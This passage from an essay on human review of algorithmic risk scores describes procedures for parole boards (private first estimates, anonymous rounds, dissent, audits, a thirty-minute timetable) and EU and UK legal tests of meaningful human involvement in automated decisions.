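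In some experiments, people readily changed views they had already recorded. The forecasters in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* entered a first forecast and still gave a company's AI more than half the weight when they revised it. Peer reviewers who had justified a score in writing changed it once they saw better evidence. But none of these experiments compared people who had written down a first view with people who had not, so it is unknown how much, if at all, recording a view makes people less willing to change it. Keeping members' written estimates private should limit any such effect, since a member can then change her estimate without embarrassment.

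Another drawback of late disclosure is that members can't use the score early on to find the parts of a long file that need attention. The Colorado child-protection teams, however, still seem to have benefited from the score even though they heard each new allegation first.

### Facts before verdicts

At the start of the meeting, the secretary reads out the facts and reasons from the members' sheets, but not the names or verdicts. Members can then question each fact. This is meant to stop a board from settling on a favourite before its members have pooled what they know. Leaving out the verdicts matters because groups make worse decisions when members learn each other's preferences first, as Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt reported in 2010.

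The chair then asks members what relevant information they have that was not among the model's inputs. They can answer only if they have a list of those inputs.

A vaguer reminder to share information achieves little. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five people a hidden profile task in which they chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups first saw a message saying that members might have different information and asking them to share it. These groups mentioned 1.3 more facts on average than groups without the message, a difference that was not quite significant. They also chose the best city less often (21% of the time against 31%), though that gap could easily be chance.

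Telling a group which subjects each member knows best may work better. *Improving deliberation*, an online guide to group decisions, cites a 1995 experiment by Stasser and colleagues in which labelling members as experts brought out information that the others lacked. A chair could introduce the probation officer as the member who knows most about burglary gangs and ask her about the man's associates.

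A board also needs an easy way to decide that it does not know enough. In two experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, while people who could consult an AI hardly ever declined. If "adjourn for more information" is a standing option on the ballot, no member has to interrupt a meeting to propose it. Delay mostly harms the prisoner, who stays in prison while the board waits, so the board should have to name the missing fact and set a date to reconvene.

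### Anonymous rounds and speaking order

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, people submit estimates and reasons anonymously, read everyone else's, and revise their own over several rounds. This prevents them from deferring to whoever is senior or speaks first. According to *Improving deliberation*, a 2001 review by Rowe and Wright found that in 12 of 14 studies, Delphi groups beat the average of people who had not interacted.

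The gain may be small. The guide also describes an experiment by Janet Sniezek, in which groups of five students forecast a campus shop's sales. Compared with the average of the members' first estimates, Delphi reduced the error by 2.3%, ordinary discussion by 0.8%, and choosing the group's best member and adopting her forecast by 7.5%. The chosen members would have done even better if they had not moved towards the group's average after the discussion. However, Sniezek tested only four groups, and nobody in her experiment saw a model's output.

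Anonymity is also hard to maintain on a small board. If only one of seven members could know that the brother has died, mentioning it identifies her, and her colleagues will want to question her about it. A sensible compromise is to keep the estimates anonymous and discuss the facts openly.

The chair should speak last in the open discussion. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model of deliberation, the first of seven speakers has about 50% of the influence on the final figure and the last has less than 1%. If the secretary displays all seven written estimates at once, no estimate can reflect what an earlier speaker said, which removes the cause of the imbalance. The argument for this is based on mathematical models, but it takes almost no effort to do.

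### Assigned and sincere dissent

Many organisations try to prevent early agreement by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the view the group is moving towards. *Improving deliberation* describes the evidence for this practice as mixed. Colleagues may discount objections from someone assigned to make them. The advocate may also miss the most important objection, which a silent member could be keeping to herself.

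In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to dissent. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking, even when the assigned dissenters held the view they argued. This suggests that a board should look for a member who already disagrees, which the first sheets make easy. If nobody disagrees, the board can assign an advocate as a weaker substitute.

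Regular objections can lead people to reject a model's advice when it is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI. Some also saw a second opinion on every review. They followed the AI's mistakes less often but rejected more of its correct answers, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Whether they were told the second opinion came from a person or another AI made no difference.

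In a further experiment, participants could choose when to see a second opinion. Those who asked for at least one relied less on the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. A board might therefore let any member call for a devil's advocate rather than appoint one for every case.

An AI can also act as devil's advocate, with no social risk to itself. In a 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues found some evidence that groups relied on a model more appropriately when a chatbot argued against its recommendation. A harder test would use a group whose members can suffer consequences for disagreeing.

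In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. Every group completed one task without AI and one with a chatbot that posted after every eight messages. In half of the groups, the chatbot wrote its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send it objections privately, which it reworded and posted as its own.

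| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Junior's objections relayed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Experience of the decision process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors liked having a chatbot that disagreed with the seniors, because they no longer stood out as the only dissenters. Having the chatbot relay the juniors' own arguments was supposed to protect them further, but it made them feel less safe. They watched the seniors dismiss those arguments, and one senior admitted, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

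Only 12 juniors tried each version, and they were playing a role. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether either version improved decisions. Groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports interviews about a similar chatbot. One junior doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

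Having a chatbot relay her point would be a poor choice for the probation officer. Her colleagues have reason to believe her because of the work she did, and they would lose that reason if the point came from a chatbot.

### AI facilitators

A facilitator manages the discussion without taking a side. Alsobay and colleagues gave some groups a chatbot, GPT-4o, that posted every 90 seconds, called on quiet members and kept a list of pros and cons. These groups mentioned 2.9 more facts than unassisted groups. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the assisted groups, compared with 39% of the unassisted groups.

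Only 23% of the groups with the chatbot chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unassisted groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the chatbot groups had simply added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. Most of their difficulty was therefore in weighing the facts rather than sharing them. Groups with a human facilitator (another participant, not a professional) did no better.

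*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 groups of three, each choosing one of three job candidates. Some groups had a facilitator that used GPT-5 to judge when a message would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate when the group agreed too quickly. It was not given the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of those without. The rate was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

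Several differences could explain why this facilitator helped and the earlier one did not. In the three-person groups, each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one member favoured the right candidate from the start. In the study of cities, everyone's information favoured the same wrong choice. The groups comparing candidates also had a rule for choosing the best one, which was to pick the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. People choosing a city had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered, as members of a parole board do.

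Part of the improvement may come from agreement itself. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were far more likely to vote unanimously. In some groups, the facilitator may only have brought the last member into agreement with the other two. Even with a facilitator that wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of only 2.3 of the six private facts they held between them about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. On a review body, a facilitator that increases agreement could suppress a justified objection as easily as a mistaken one.

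*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind studies with 879 participants. Groups of three divided a total of $7,200 in real money between charities, with or without an AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus. Participants preferred the discussions with AI, mainly because they found them more inclusive, but neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened.

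These studies do not show whether facilitation improves judgement, because dividing money between charities has no correct answer. However, the studies do show that a board should not evaluate an AI facilitator by asking members whether they liked it. A secretary with a checklist can collect the sheets, read out the facts and call on quiet members, and is less likely than an AI facilitator to steer the result unnoticed.

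### Reasons, votes and minority opinions

Board members have less reason to follow the score to protect themselves when they are judged by how they reached a decision rather than by its outcome. De Wilde and colleagues found that anchors had less effect on groups that had to account for their process, which supports this approach.

That account should include a written reason for following the score as well as for departing from it, so that both choices take the same effort. Spain's one-way duty requires a reason for only one of them. This recommendation is based on reasoning alone, not on empirical evidence.

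 The cost is modest. Two minutes of writing per case adds 80 minutes to a day of forty cases.

The bigger risk is that members copy a stock phrase or the model's reasons, as most of the specialists who analysed data with an AI agent did. A board can guard against this by drawing its reasons from the sheets members wrote before they saw the score, and by naming the strongest evidence against its decision.

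The vote should be secret, so that members cannot change their votes to match a colleague's. Any member who disagrees can then attach a short minority opinion, signed or unsigned. This makes it harder for dissent to disappear from the record, as it did at NASA during *Columbia*'s last flight. A written opinion would also give a court or a later board the facts that the majority discounted. However, a cautious member could dissent routinely to protect herself, and a named dissenter may attract pressure from politicians or the press. No experiment described here tested minority opinions on a board that uses scores.

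### Checking decisions afterwards

An audit compares the board's decisions with what later happened to the people concerned. It should cover cases where the board followed the score as well as cases where it overrode it, because the board can make just as many mistakes by following a score.

Suppose the board releases 50 men whose scores imply a 60% risk of a new arrest, and 20 of them (40%) are arrested. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so the board seems to have picked men who were safer than their scores implied. With ten releases and four arrests, the interval would run from 17% to 69%. Because that range includes 60%, auditors couldn't tell whether the board had picked safer men. A small board may need several years of overrides to provide enough cases for an audit.

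The tool may also overstate everyone's risk. Auditors can check this by looking at men with low scores whom the board released. If they too are arrested less often than the manual predicts, the board deserves less credit for overriding high scores. Decisions to refuse release despite a low score are harder to assess, because nobody learns what the man would have done if released.

The first sheets allow a more detailed audit. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts it as correct reliance when a person starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and switches. By comparing the sheets with the outcomes, auditors can count these cases among released prisoners, as well as cases in which members abandoned a view that turned out to be right. Auditors should not set a target for overrides, since members could meet it by overriding correct advice.

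Outcomes take years, but a board can test sooner whether its members are paying attention by inserting scores that it knows to be wrong. Airport security services similarly add images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of luggage. The file has to contain evidence of the error, such as a conviction that belongs to another man, because members who follow a wrong score without such evidence have done nothing wrong. The test should also include surprising scores that are correct, so that members do not learn to reject anything unusual.

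A false score in a live case could keep somebody in prison, so it is safest to plant errors in closed cases with the names changed. Members may notice that a case is old and read it more carefully than usual. The results will also be imprecise, since a board that misses 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The case for this test, too, rests on argument and on the analogy with airports.

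### A thirty-minute case

The timetable below combines these steps for a board of seven whose members have read the file, without the score, before they arrive.

| Minutes | Step | Failure it targets | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Each member writes a decision, a risk estimate, reasons and any fact missing from the file | Anchoring and silence | Individual experiments with AI, with mixed results; group experiments without AI |
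| 4–10 | The secretary reads out facts and reasons without names or verdicts, and members question them | Settling on a favourite too early | Group experiments without AI |
| 10–13 | The secretary reveals the score, what it predicts and its inputs, and the chair asks what it missed | Ignoring a fact or counting it twice | Argument |
| 13–15 | Members write second estimates, and the secretary displays all seven anonymously | Deference to senior members | Group experiments without AI |
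| 15–24 | Open discussion, starting with the member furthest from the score and ending with the chair | Influence of the first speaker | Mathematical models and argument |
| 24–26 | Secret vote to release, refuse or adjourn | Pressure to agree or to guess | Argument; individual experiments with AI for the option to adjourn |
| 26–30 | The board writes its reasons, and dissenters add theirs | Unexamined agreement and lost dissent | Argument |
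| Later | Audits and planted errors | Mistakes that nobody notices | Argument |

For the burglar whose score of 72 implies a 60% risk, the seven members' first estimates might be 35%, 45%, 48%, 55%, 55%, 60% and 65%. The board refuses parole above 50%, so four of the seven lean towards refusal. The probation officer gave the lowest estimate. When the secretary reads out her reason, that the man's brother has died, members ask how she knows and whether the man ever burgled alone. The probation officer explains that he committed every burglary with his brother.

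The secretary then reveals the score. The list of inputs shows that the tool's only question about criminal associates was answered when the man arrived in prison. His brother was still alive then, so the score does not reflect the brother's death. The second estimates are 40%, 42%, 45%, 48%, 52%, 55% and 60%, which now favour release by four to three.

The discussion can concentrate on whether the death of the man's only known accomplice halves the odds of a new arrest, which puts the risk at about 43%, or reduces them by only a fifth, which puts it at about 55%. Three members prefer the smaller reduction because he has been looking for new partners in prison. Nobody changes sides, and the board votes to release him. It records that it departed from the score because the tool did not take the accomplice's death into account. The minority records its concern about new partners.

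If one more member had shared that concern, the board would have refused parole after an equally careful discussion. Whether he is arrested again will be weak evidence of which side was right, since either outcome is possible at a risk of 43% or 55%.

A board with forty cases would need twenty hours to give each one the full thirty-minute procedure. It could instead write first sheets for all forty, which takes two hours and 40 minutes, and complete the remaining 26 minutes of the procedure for only ten, which takes another four hours and 20 minutes. It should choose cases in which the members disagree, the majority disagrees with the score, or any sheet contains a fact that is missing from the file. The missing facts are especially important, because one member may know something relevant that the six who agree with the score do not. A few unanimous cases, picked at random, would show whether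 the selection overlooks anything.

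## Legal tests of substantive human review

European and British law attach consequences to decisions in which human involvement was only a formality, so courts and regulators have had to work out how to identify such decisions. Neither body of law requires a board to follow a timetable like this one.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU rule, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A committee's vote does not automatically take a decision outside the rule. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes 2017 guidelines in which EU data protection authorities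 insisted on meaningful human involvement, "not a token review".

The GDPR covers lenders, employers and benefit agencies. Police and prison authorities generally come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule, so court rulings on Article 22 apply to most parole decisions only by analogy.

### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be a decision. A German lender had turned down a woman identified as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

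Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effects were also clear, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The remaining question was whether a probability is a decision. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability, and concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that "plays a determining role" in whether the bank lends.

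The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain its score. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

If a committee nearly always follows an outside supplier's score, the law may therefore treat the score as a decision before any member has voted, and the supplier then needs one of the three exceptions. The supplier does not need an exception if the committee only considers the score among other evidence, so whether the supplier is acting lawfully can depend on how the committee uses the score.

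A high agreement rate is poor evidence that a committee draws strongly on a score. Suppose a board hears 100 cases, releases all 90 prisoners with low scores and refuses five of the ten with high scores. It has agreed with the tool in 95% of cases but refused only half of the high-scoring prisoners. Even a board that refused all ten might have made the same decisions without the score. Finding out would require a comparison like the one Pennsylvania's late forecasts allowed. The Court of Justice did not need such a comparison because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, it relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The judgment gives no percentage above which reliance becomes strong.

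It also leaves open how far the reasoning applies to a score that an organisation produces for its own committee. The gap that worried the Court is smaller there, because the organisation that makes the decision can also explain the score. It would matter more whether the committee's review was merely token.

A later ruling, C-203/22 of February 2025, strengthened the right to an explanation. According to Rijo, an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

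The largest recent penalty is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026 (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber has appealed. Its software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and 171 French drivers had complained (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that no human reviewed these decisions from 2018 to 2022, so the case did not test the boundary between real and token review. It would be much harder to decide whether a committee that meets, talks for two minutes and votes with the score has done a real review.

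### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions about individuals, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of high-risk AI systems. In the European Commission's current text, developers must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely.

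To understand a tool, a parole board would presumably need to know which inputs it uses and which event it predicts. To interpret its output correctly, the board would also need to know whether the score is a probability. Louisiana's rule that a board cannot release anybody with a moderate score would be hard to reconcile with a power to disregard the output.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system makes recommendations. This is a modest requirement, since a board could understand automation bias and still open every case with the score. Warning people about anchoring did not reduce it in the replications that Röseler reported. Article 14 does not require anyone to withhold the output until members have formed a view.

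The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the areas where a wrong match can do the most harm.

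"Separately" in Article 14 suggests that each person must do their own check, but it does not clearly require independent judgment, because nothing in the article prevents the second person from knowing what the first concluded. Recital 73 of the Act allows one of the two to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic logs of the two checks could be enough. Article 12, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires those logs to identify the people who took part, but not to record what each of them thought before hearing from the other.

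A second officer's check catches fewer errors when the two officers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each officer would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, only 1% of false matches get past both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%, and if the second officer always copies the first, it is 10%. Some correlation is likely even when the officers never speak, since both know that the system has reported a match. But the rule protects dissent in one way that most boards do not. Both officers have to confirm the match, so one who doubts it can block any action without persuading the other.

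None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Tools that public authorities already use may have until August 2030, a date also given in FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

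### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same test applies to law enforcement under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act 2018.

The UK test resembles the EU's ban on token review, but failing it has different consequences. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK generally permits them with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British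 organisation whose committee merely approves scores may therefore be acting lawfully, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain a human review and contest the result. An organisation that wrongly believes its committee really reviews decisions is unlikely to have offered these safeguards.

Under the ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), meaningful human involvement means that the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. The review has to happen for every person. Spot checks are not enough because unchecked cases have had no human involvement.

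The ICO applied this test to employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most of these employers thought their managers made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees candidates rated red, amber or green. She reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and properly reviewed the green candidates. A parole board that discussed borderline cases but refused everyone with a high score without discussion would have the same problem.

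Regulators do not treat agreement with a system as proof of a token review. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the output and could not show they had genuinely assessed it. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that they could override the output without penalty.

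The current draft asks organisations to record how the human was involved. Sheets that members complete before they see the score would be much better evidence than minutes stating that the board "considered all the information". They would also help a board that has time to discuss only ten of its forty cases in full, because every member would still have read the file and written down a decision in the other thirty, which is more than a spot check.

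The ICO's guidance is not final. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require it to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

### Whether a required human improves the decision

These rules require a person to take part, but they don't require evidence that the person improves decisions. The policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2021 that people are often unable to provide the oversight that such laws expect, and that their presence can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), which cites Green,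 explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. For example, it is easier for an inspector to check that a stop button works than to check that the person beside it is still paying attention.

The experiments give this objection some support, since neither cognitive forcing nor group discussion of COMPAS predictions clearly improved overall accuracy. The Colorado trial is more encouraging, but it did not compare the teams' decisions with those that would have followed from the score alone.

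Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, goes further, arguing that human oversight under the AI Act is ineffective in practice. He writes that the Act depends on officials having the time to study each file, the skill to interpret the model and the backing to contradict it. Spanish officials often have none of these. He describes the same pressure to agree that Spain's risk table puts on treatment boards, and adds that when an official follows the system, their signature makes the result look like a human judgement. His account of this pressure is convincing, but he bases it on legal texts, audits and earlier research. Article 14's duties for high-risk systems have not started to apply, so he cannot yet show that they have failed.

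Defenders of the rules can reply that the rules serve purposes besides accuracy. A driver whom Uber's software wrongly flags for fraud needs somebody who can listen to his explanation and restore his account, even if the software is right about 99 drivers in 100. Someone also has to answer for the decision. These are good reasons to require a reviewer with real authority, but they don't justify a token reviewer, who can neither correct the mistake nor fairly take responsibility for it.

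The right to respond may also improve decisions by bringing out information that the model lacked. The burglar in the hypothetical parole case knows that his brother is dead. If he learns that the score depends partly on his criminal associates, he can tell the board about the death himself, even if the probation officer doesn't mention it. This works less well for facts that count against him, which he has no reason to volunteer.

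If the aim is contestability and responsibility, a human may not need to take part in every initial decision. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, a review that the person affected can request afterwards. An accurate model with a serious appeal process could serve people better than a committee that approves every score. But appeals only help those who use them, and a prisoner without a lawyer may not know what to challenge. The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often these reviews change the result, which would at least show whether any appeals succeed.

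### One reviewer or five

The rules mostly describe a single reviewer, and it is not obvious how they apply to a group. The ICO wants a human with the authority to alter the decision. No member of a five-member board has that authority alone, so the test presumably applies to the board as a whole. Suppose one member studies the file and votes for release, while the other four glance at the score and vote to refuse. The board had the power to depart from the score, and one member gave the case real thought, but the refusal rests on four votes that would probably count as rubber-stamping if each had come from a person deciding alone.

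The ICO's rule on timing requires only that people become involved before the decision takes effect, so a board can comply whether it reads the score first or last. None of Article 22, Article 14 or the ICO's draft sets an order of speaking, requires separate first views from committee members, or includes a test of whether anyone had information that the model lacked.

They do not require a record of dissent either. A board could document its human involvement in one paragraph on behalf of all five members, without mentioning that the probation officer disagreed or why. By contrast, US federal rules require the minutes of research ethics committees to record how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, and to summarise the discussion of disputed issues.
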